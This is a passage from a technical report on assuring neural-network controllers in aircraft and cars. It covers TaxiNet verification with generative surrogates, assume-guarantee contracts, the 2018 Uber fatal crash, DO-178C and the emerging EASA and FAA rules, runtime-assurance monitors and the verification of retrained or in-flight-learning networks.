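Katz and colleagues studied TaxiNet, a network that helps steer a taxiing Cessna using a camera on its wing. It estimates the distance $p$ from the centreline in metres and the heading error $\theta$ in degrees, and a simple control law turns these into a steering angle:

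$$\phi=-0.74\,p-0.44\,\theta$$

To analyse the loop, they needed a function that maps the aircraft's position to the camera image. For this, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images while a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers for anything else that can change the picture, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

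Joining the generator to TaxiNet gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the range of steering angles over every state in the cell and every permitted value of the other two inputs. From these ranges, a program worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next.

The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large set of starting states. It was inconclusive mainly where the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees also reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

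These guarantees hold for every image the generator can produce, but not necessarily for images from a real camera. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and show one 200-metre stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists two simplifications that made the proof feasible. The researchers reduced the colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 in greyscale, and replaced the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

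The researchers also narrowed the range of the extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36 percent of the possible combinations. They did this because images near the edge of the range often contained unrealistic artefacts. The reason is sensible, but they changed the set of images after seeing their first verification results.

Katz and colleagues measured how much the generator misses by computing the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. This measure is well suited to choosing between two generators, which is how they used it, but it is weaker evidence about new images because the generator had learned from the same training images. Even when the distance is small, the proof doesn't extend to the real image unless the verifier also allows for changes of that size around every generated image. The researchers left adding this allowance to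 future work.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the GAN's extra numbers with physical quantities such as lighting. A proof for a range of these quantities covers conditions that an engineer can name. They compare the resulting generators with GANs on taxiing and on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. For the car, they divide the starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells.

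| Generator | Structural similarity to held-out images (1 = identical) | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour images | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the collisions would happen with any controller. According to the published constants, full braking decelerates the car at 7.9 m/s², so stopping from 30 m/s takes 57 metres. From nearly a third of the starting area, the car cannot stop in time.

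The only complete result uses the generator whose images are less realistic. Akinwande and colleagues observe that the GANs reproduce the average brightness of a scene but lose its structure, so a proof over such images is weak evidence about a car that has to recognise an obstacle. The world model's images are much more realistic, and all but three of its undecided cells are undecided only because the researchers had not yet analysed them. But both generators imitate a driving simulator instead of a real camera, and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera it replaces.

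### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers can also divide the proof into two parts with an assume-guarantee contract, in which each part of a system guarantees something as long as the other parts meet their own guarantees. The perception network guarantees a maximum error, and the control engineers prove that the control loop is safe for every error up to that maximum.

For TaxiNet's control law, a rough version takes a few lines. Suppose the estimated position is never wrong by more than $E_p$ metres and the estimated heading by more than $E_\theta$ degrees. A constant error shifts the path to where the control law commands no steering, at most $E_p+0.59\,E_\theta$ metres from the centreline. The loop is well damped, so even errors that change at the worst moments add only about 1 percent. For small angles, and once the effect of the starting position has faded,

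$$|p|\ \le\ 1.01\,(E_p+0.59\,E_\theta)$$

With errors of up to 1 metre and 2 degrees, the aircraft stays within about 2.2 metres of the centreline. The calculation needs no images and no knowledge of the network. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to show that the new version meets the same error limits. They can also work backwards from the width of the runway to the accuracy they need. The limits have to hold in every position the aircraft can reach, including unusual ones it passes through while recovering from a bad start.

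The difficult part is justifying values for $E_p$ and $E_\theta$. An average error isn't enough. One of the braking networks of Akinwande and colleagues misjudges distance by 0.38 metres on average, which doesn't exclude an error of 20 metres on some image. Tests can support a statement such as "the error is below 1 metre on 99.9 percent of images". But the braking system uses 20 images a second, or 238 in a run of 11.9 seconds. If the errors were independent, about one run in five would include an error of 1 metre or more. In practice, bad images tend to come one after another, so the errors would affect fewer runs but last longer, which is worse for a control loop.

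A verifier can compute a strict limit on the error over all the images a generator can produce, but that limit has the same weakness as the proofs about TaxiNet. A more accurate network can also take longer to verify. Akinwande and colleagues tried a larger perception network that measured distance more than twice as accurately as a simpler one, but they could verify only 10 cells with it in the time the simpler one needed for 120.

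Contracts work better where geometry determines the measurements. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues verified a simulated model racing car that measures the distance to the track's walls with 1,081 laser rays. A formula gives the length of each ray from the layout of the walls and the car's position.

The proof divides tracks into five kinds of segment, such as a straight or a sharp left turn. For each kind, it shows that a car that enters within a certain region reaches the exit region without crashing. Every exit region also fits inside the entry region of any segment that may follow, so the proof covers tracks of any length and approximation errors don't build up from one segment to the next.

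A separate network predicts the type of segment, and it can be wrong because a corner beyond the laser's range looks like a straight. Ivanov and colleagues verified the whole controller, including what it does after a wrong prediction.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

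According to Smart Cities Dive, the NTSB found that the system's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept changing its classification between vehicle, pedestrian and "other". It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Each change of label discarded the object's tracking history, so the system had no reliable estimate of where she was going. A tracker estimates speed by comparing positions over time. If each measured position can be wrong by 10 centimetres, two measurements a tenth of a second apart can give a speed wrong by 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. Over a full second, the error falls to 0.2 metres per second, but a tracker that keeps restarting never accumulates a full second of measurements.

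A test of the classifier alone would have given little warning, because it scores each label separately. Correcting a wrong label improves that score, but in this system it also erased the history. This would have happened whether a neural network or a hand-written program produced the labels.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that the system then held back planned braking for one second, using a feature called "action suppression" that was meant to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. During that second, the system alerted the safety driver and handed over control. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, which left 0.2 seconds when it ended.

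In terms of contracts, the delay was acceptable only if the driver was watching the road and could react almost immediately. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device, and that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one less than five months earlier. The car also came with its manufacturer's emergency braking. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, says Uber had switched this off because the manufacturer's radar might interfere with Uber's.

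Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians, because the engineers already knew the case it had to pass.

### The operating domain and unwritten requirements

Validation has to cover the system's operating domain, meaning the conditions engineers designed it for, such as road types, weather, light, speeds and the behaviour of other people. A narrower domain makes proofs easier. Bak and Tran could prove their rounded system safe once they required speeds of at least 1,000 feet per second (about 680 miles per hour). Aircraft have to fly slower than that to land, so the restriction helps only if another system takes over at lower speeds.

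Engineers also have to describe the domain in terms that someone can check before and during use. A pilot can tell whether it is daytime and whether the runway is dry, but not whether the camera's next image is one that a particular generator could have produced. Akinwande and colleagues partly address this problem by using physical quantities in the generator. Someone still has to compare the generator's images with photographs taken under the same conditions, and both the generator and the comparison will omit any conditions that nobody thought to include.

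A specification can easily omit the behaviour of other people. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that Uber's system wasn't designed to expect pedestrians there. A verifier could have proved that the software handled every pedestrian in a crosswalk correctly without revealing this omission. Uber could not have solved the problem by declaring such pedestrians outside the operating domain, because people on ordinary streets don't cross only at crosswalks.

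No method can guarantee that a list of requirements is complete. Engineers look for gaps by studying accidents, asking people who know the roads or aircraft, and watching the system in trials. They can also write requirements that depend less on foreseeing every case, such as a rule to avoid any object on a collision course, whatever it is. The mailing-list post points out that Uber's software could not have had this rule, because the changing labels left the software without a reliable path for the object. The rule doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian or a list of places where one might cross, but it does require a tracker that keeps an object's history when its label changes. Engineers can specify and test such a tracker.

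## What regulators accept, and monitoring during operation

An aviation authority must accept the evidence for a neural network before an airliner can carry passengers with the network on board. For airborne software, the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both recognise the standard DO-178C as the way to show compliance.

### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26. The standard requires evidence of a disciplined process and sets no failure rate for software.

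Engineers refine system requirements into high-level software requirements, and those into low-level requirements detailed enough that a programmer can write the code without further information. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and then measure coverage to find code that no requirement explains.

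A network breaks this chain between the high-level and low-level requirements. Engineers can treat the layers and weights as the low-level requirements, and the code that evaluates the network then traces to them perfectly, but no individual weight traces to a high-level requirement. Full structural coverage also no longer reveals unintended behaviour.

Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, doesn't have to meet either of these objectives, so a neural network at that level can satisfy DO-178C almost as written. A network that replaces a flight control law cannot, because it would normally be level A.

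The standard's formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets a proof replace some tests if the method is sound. Engineers also have to qualify a tool if its output replaces a check and nobody verifies that output. Qualifying a neural network verifier would be difficult, given the false proofs in the verification competitions. Proof certificates could help, because engineers would then need to qualify only the small program that checks the certificates.

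### Proposed replacements

Learning assurance is EASA's term for showing that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, and that the result generalises and is robust. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare EASA's guidance with the FAA's approach and with ARP6983/ED-324, a draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE.

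| Evidence | EASA concept papers | FAA characteristics | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Complete, accurate, correctly labelled, suited to the operating domain | Cover all valid input values | Quality criteria, documented collection and preparation |
| Robustness | Performance in adverse conditions and under small input changes | Sensitivity of the output to input changes | Verification against the component's requirements |
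| Generalisation | Quantified bounds | Expected error and a statistical level of confidence | Performance thresholds from system requirements |
| General numerical limits | None | None | None |

None of the three columns mentions the stability of a control loop. EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded in their ForMuLA project that formal methods can assess a model's "stability", but there the word refers to how much the model's output changes under small disturbances. A closed loop still has to meet the existing margin requirements, which were written for controllers that have a gain.

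The FAA and EASA disagree about what to examine. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the finished network. This concern is reasonable, since a well-documented process can still produce a bad network. But the first of the FAA's characteristics compares a network's output with the modelling data, so the F-15's network would have done well on it despite being trained on data for the wrong nozzles. EASA's requirement to document where data came from and whether they suit the operating domain would have been more likely to expose the mistake.

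The bounds on generalisation are the most mathematical of the new demands. For a network chosen from $M$ candidates with the help of $n$ independent examples, a standard result holds with 95 percent confidence:

$$\text{true error rate}-\text{measured error rate}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(20M)}{2n}}$$

If the examples played no part in choosing the network, $M=1$, and 3,000 examples limit the gap to 2.2 percentage points. If engineers use the training examples themselves, $M$ is the number of networks that training could have produced. With 13,000 weights of 8 bits each, that is $2^{104{,}000}$ networks, and limiting the gap to even 10 points requires 3.6 million examples. Sharper theoretical bounds exist, but for most projects a separate test set will be more practical evidence, as long as it matches the operating conditions.

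The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) has a machine learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A. ECSS handbooks give only non-binding guidance, so each project has to write its own limits on data quality, robustness and error into its contracts.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

None of the new aviation rules is final. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, which is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was planned for 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

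The joint standard is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot still to be addressed. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

When it appears, the first issue of the standard will exclude most of the controllers discussed in this report, because it covers only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and only up to level C. EASA likewise intends to begin with offline supervised learning and to accept no network at level A or B. The cart controller with a certified disk margin was trained by reinforcement learning, so it would fall outside the standard even with frozen weights. EUROCAE plans an analysis in mid-2027 of what reinforcement learning would require. EASA (2026) already covers reinforcement learning and more autonomous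 systems in a draft concept paper released in June, but that paper is guidance, and its consultation closed only in August.

The FAA is not preparing a comparable set of rules. Its 2024 roadmap favours starting with low-risk applications and settling new questions case by case, through documents called issue papers. An applicant can therefore offer unusual evidence, such as a certified margin, but has to persuade the FAA that it is adequate.

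### A network that the FAA has considered

The best-documented case is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function because its failure would have little effect. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

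Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe three kinds of evidence that Collins documented: the network's design and operating domain, the data and training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the agreement. The approval covers a method of showing compliance, but equipment that contains the network still needs its own approval.

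The case was also favourable because the network imitates an existing algorithm, so testers could presumably compute the right answer for any input. They cannot do this for a camera network. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the Swiss company Daedalean expected to certify PilotEye, which detects objects from a cockpit camera, by early 2025 at the latest. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing later, were still expecting EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

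The 1999 F-15 flights used a neural network in a much more critical role, but on a research aircraft with a test pilot who could switch back to the conventional controller.

### Switching to a backup in time

Runtime assurance automates that pilot's job. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and switches control to a simple, verified backup controller before the state leaves the region from which the backup can recover. Until then the network may issue any command, so engineers don't have to prove anything about its output.

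Switching takes time, so the monitor has to start before the state reaches the edge of the recovery region. It has to switch if any command from the network could take the system outside the region before the switch is complete.

The drifting plant from earlier sections, now with wind, makes this concrete:

$$\dot x=x-u+d,\qquad |u|\le1,\qquad |d|\le0.1$$

The backup issues the command $2x$, cut off at ±1. At full command it moves the state inward against the worst wind as long as $|x|<0.9$, which is its recovery region. The worst thing the network could do at a positive $x$ is to command −1 and push the state further out. After a time $T$ the state would be at most $(x+1.1)e^T-1.1$, and this has to stay below 0.9. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.05, the monitor therefore has to switch when the measured $|x|$ exceeds

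$$2e^{-T}-1.15$$

Here $T$ includes the interval between two checks as well as the time to compute, switch and move the actuator. With $T=0.1$ seconds the threshold is about 0.66, and with 0.2 seconds it is 0.49. Above 0.55 seconds no positive threshold exists, so the backup would have to fly the aircraft all the time.

Engineers still have to verify several things:

- The recovery region depends on a model of the plant, with all the errors that a model can have. But the backup is simple, so the methods of earlier sections work much better on it than on a large network.
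- The monitor needs its own reliable measurement of the state. If it relies on the same camera network as the controller, one wrong estimate can mislead both.
- The software must guarantee that the network can't overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its computing time.
- Handing control back too early can make the system alternate between the two controllers. In the example the state would remain within 0.9, but it might never settle.

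The US research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) assessed runtime assurance among other methods and concluded that safety-critical use still requires significant advances in assurance and certification. In Europe, too, runtime assurance is not yet enough to allow neural networks in critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not let a network's assurance level be reduced merely because the network is one part of a larger system.

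### Is the network still useful behind a monitor?

One objection is that a cautious monitor removes much of the benefit of having a network. In the example, the backup can recover from 0.9, but the monitor switches from the network to the backup at 0.66. The network therefore can't be used far from equilibrium, even if it was meant to perform better than the backup there.

Much of this loss comes from assuming the worst command. A monitor that sees each command before the actuator does can check that command instead. If the actuator holds each command for 0.1 seconds, and the check itself takes negligible time, the limits for a positive $x$ become:

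| Command from the network | Allowed up to a measured $x$ of |
|---|---|
| −1 (outward) | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 (fully inward) | 0.85 |

The monitor now intervenes only when a command would take the system out of the recovery region, so a network that steers sensibly keeps control almost to the region's edge. But this monitor is more complicated, and engineers have to verify it to the same standard as the backup.

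Some situations have no safe backup. The car in the braking study needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, so a monitor that detects an obstacle at 40 metres can't prevent the collision. The usual solution is to act earlier and stay in situations where a backup exists. At 15 metres per second, the same car stops in about 14 metres. The monitor could therefore limit the speed to what an independent sensor can confirm is safe, though this would make journeys slower.

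Switching to a safe backup isn't possible when an aircraft is so badly damaged that only the network can fly it. The network may then be worth using without a guarantee, since the alternative is to lose the aircraft. The monitor is still needed to keep the network from taking over a healthy aircraft, which does have a safe backup.

### Retraining

A retrained network is a different function, so tests and proofs for the old one don't automatically apply. The proof behind a monitor still applies if it assumes the network may issue the worst possible command, because it then holds for any network. The proof for the control half of an assume-guarantee contract also still applies.

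Regression testing means repeating the earlier tests to see whether anything has become worse. It finds some mistakes quickly, but the new network may have learned from those very tests. Engineers can recover more of the old evidence by comparing the two networks on fresh inputs. The new classifier can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

$$p_{\text{new}}\ \le\ p_{\text{old}}+P(\text{the two disagree})$$

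Suppose the old network passed 30,000 independent trials without a failure, which bounds its failure rate at 0.01 percent. If the old and new networks agree on 300,000 new, unlabeled images, their disagreement rate is below 0.001 percent and the new network's failure rate is below 0.011 percent, with at least 90 percent confidence in both bounds together. If they disagree on 1 percent of the images, adding the two rates gives a loose bound, but people need to label only those 3,000 images to find out which network was right.

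Proofs can also carry over to a retrained controller. A verifier can run the old and new controllers side by side and bound the difference between their commands. In the discrete tanh loop, a difference of at most 0.04 has the same effect as the model error of 0.004 per step considered earlier, so the stability result for that error still holds. If the difference is larger, engineers can keep the old Lyapunov function and check only whether it works with the new weights. They can also reuse the boxes from the previous verification and split them further only where the new bounds fail. This incremental verification saves little work if retraining has substantially changed the network's behaviour, as it may have been intended to do.

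### Learning in flight

A network that learns in flight is meant to change its behaviour, so it never has a final version to test. Jacklin and colleagues note that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, requires software in service to behave as it did during verification.

The learning process can itself become unstable. Suppose the software estimates how strongly a control surface acts, a number $b$, from the response $y=bu$ to each command $u$. It corrects its estimate $\hat b$ with a learning gain $K$:

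$$\hat b_{\text{new}}=\hat b+K\,u\,(y-\hat b\,u)$$

Each step multiplies the error in $\hat b$ by $1-Ku^2$. With $K=1$, a command of 1 removes the error in one step, and a repeated command of 1.5 makes the error grow by 25 percent per step. With commands of 0.1, the software needs about 230 steps, or 23 seconds at ten steps a second, to reduce the error tenfold. An engineer would therefore have to verify the learning for every sequence of commands the pilot might give. Jacklin and colleagues describe a related problem: when a controller works well, it hardly changes its commands, and the software begins to learn from sensor noise. Deliberately disturbing the commands can prevent this, but they consider such fixes very difficult to verify.

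A fixed limit on the network's correction makes a proof possible again. If learning can change the command by at most 0.1, engineers can treat the change as extra wind, and the backup's recovery region in the example shrinks from 0.9 to 0.8. A correction this small may not compensate for a broken control surface.

Engineers can also monitor the learning. For the later F-15 controller, Gupta and colleagues built a tool that computes a confidence interval for the network's output while it learns. In a simulation at 20,000 feet, one of the small control surfaces in front of the wings failed. The interval was narrow before the failure, widened sharply when it occurred, and narrowed again as the network adapted. The widening gives the pilot a useful warning, but a monitor that switched the network off whenever the interval widened would do so just after the failure, when the aircraft needs the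 network to adapt.
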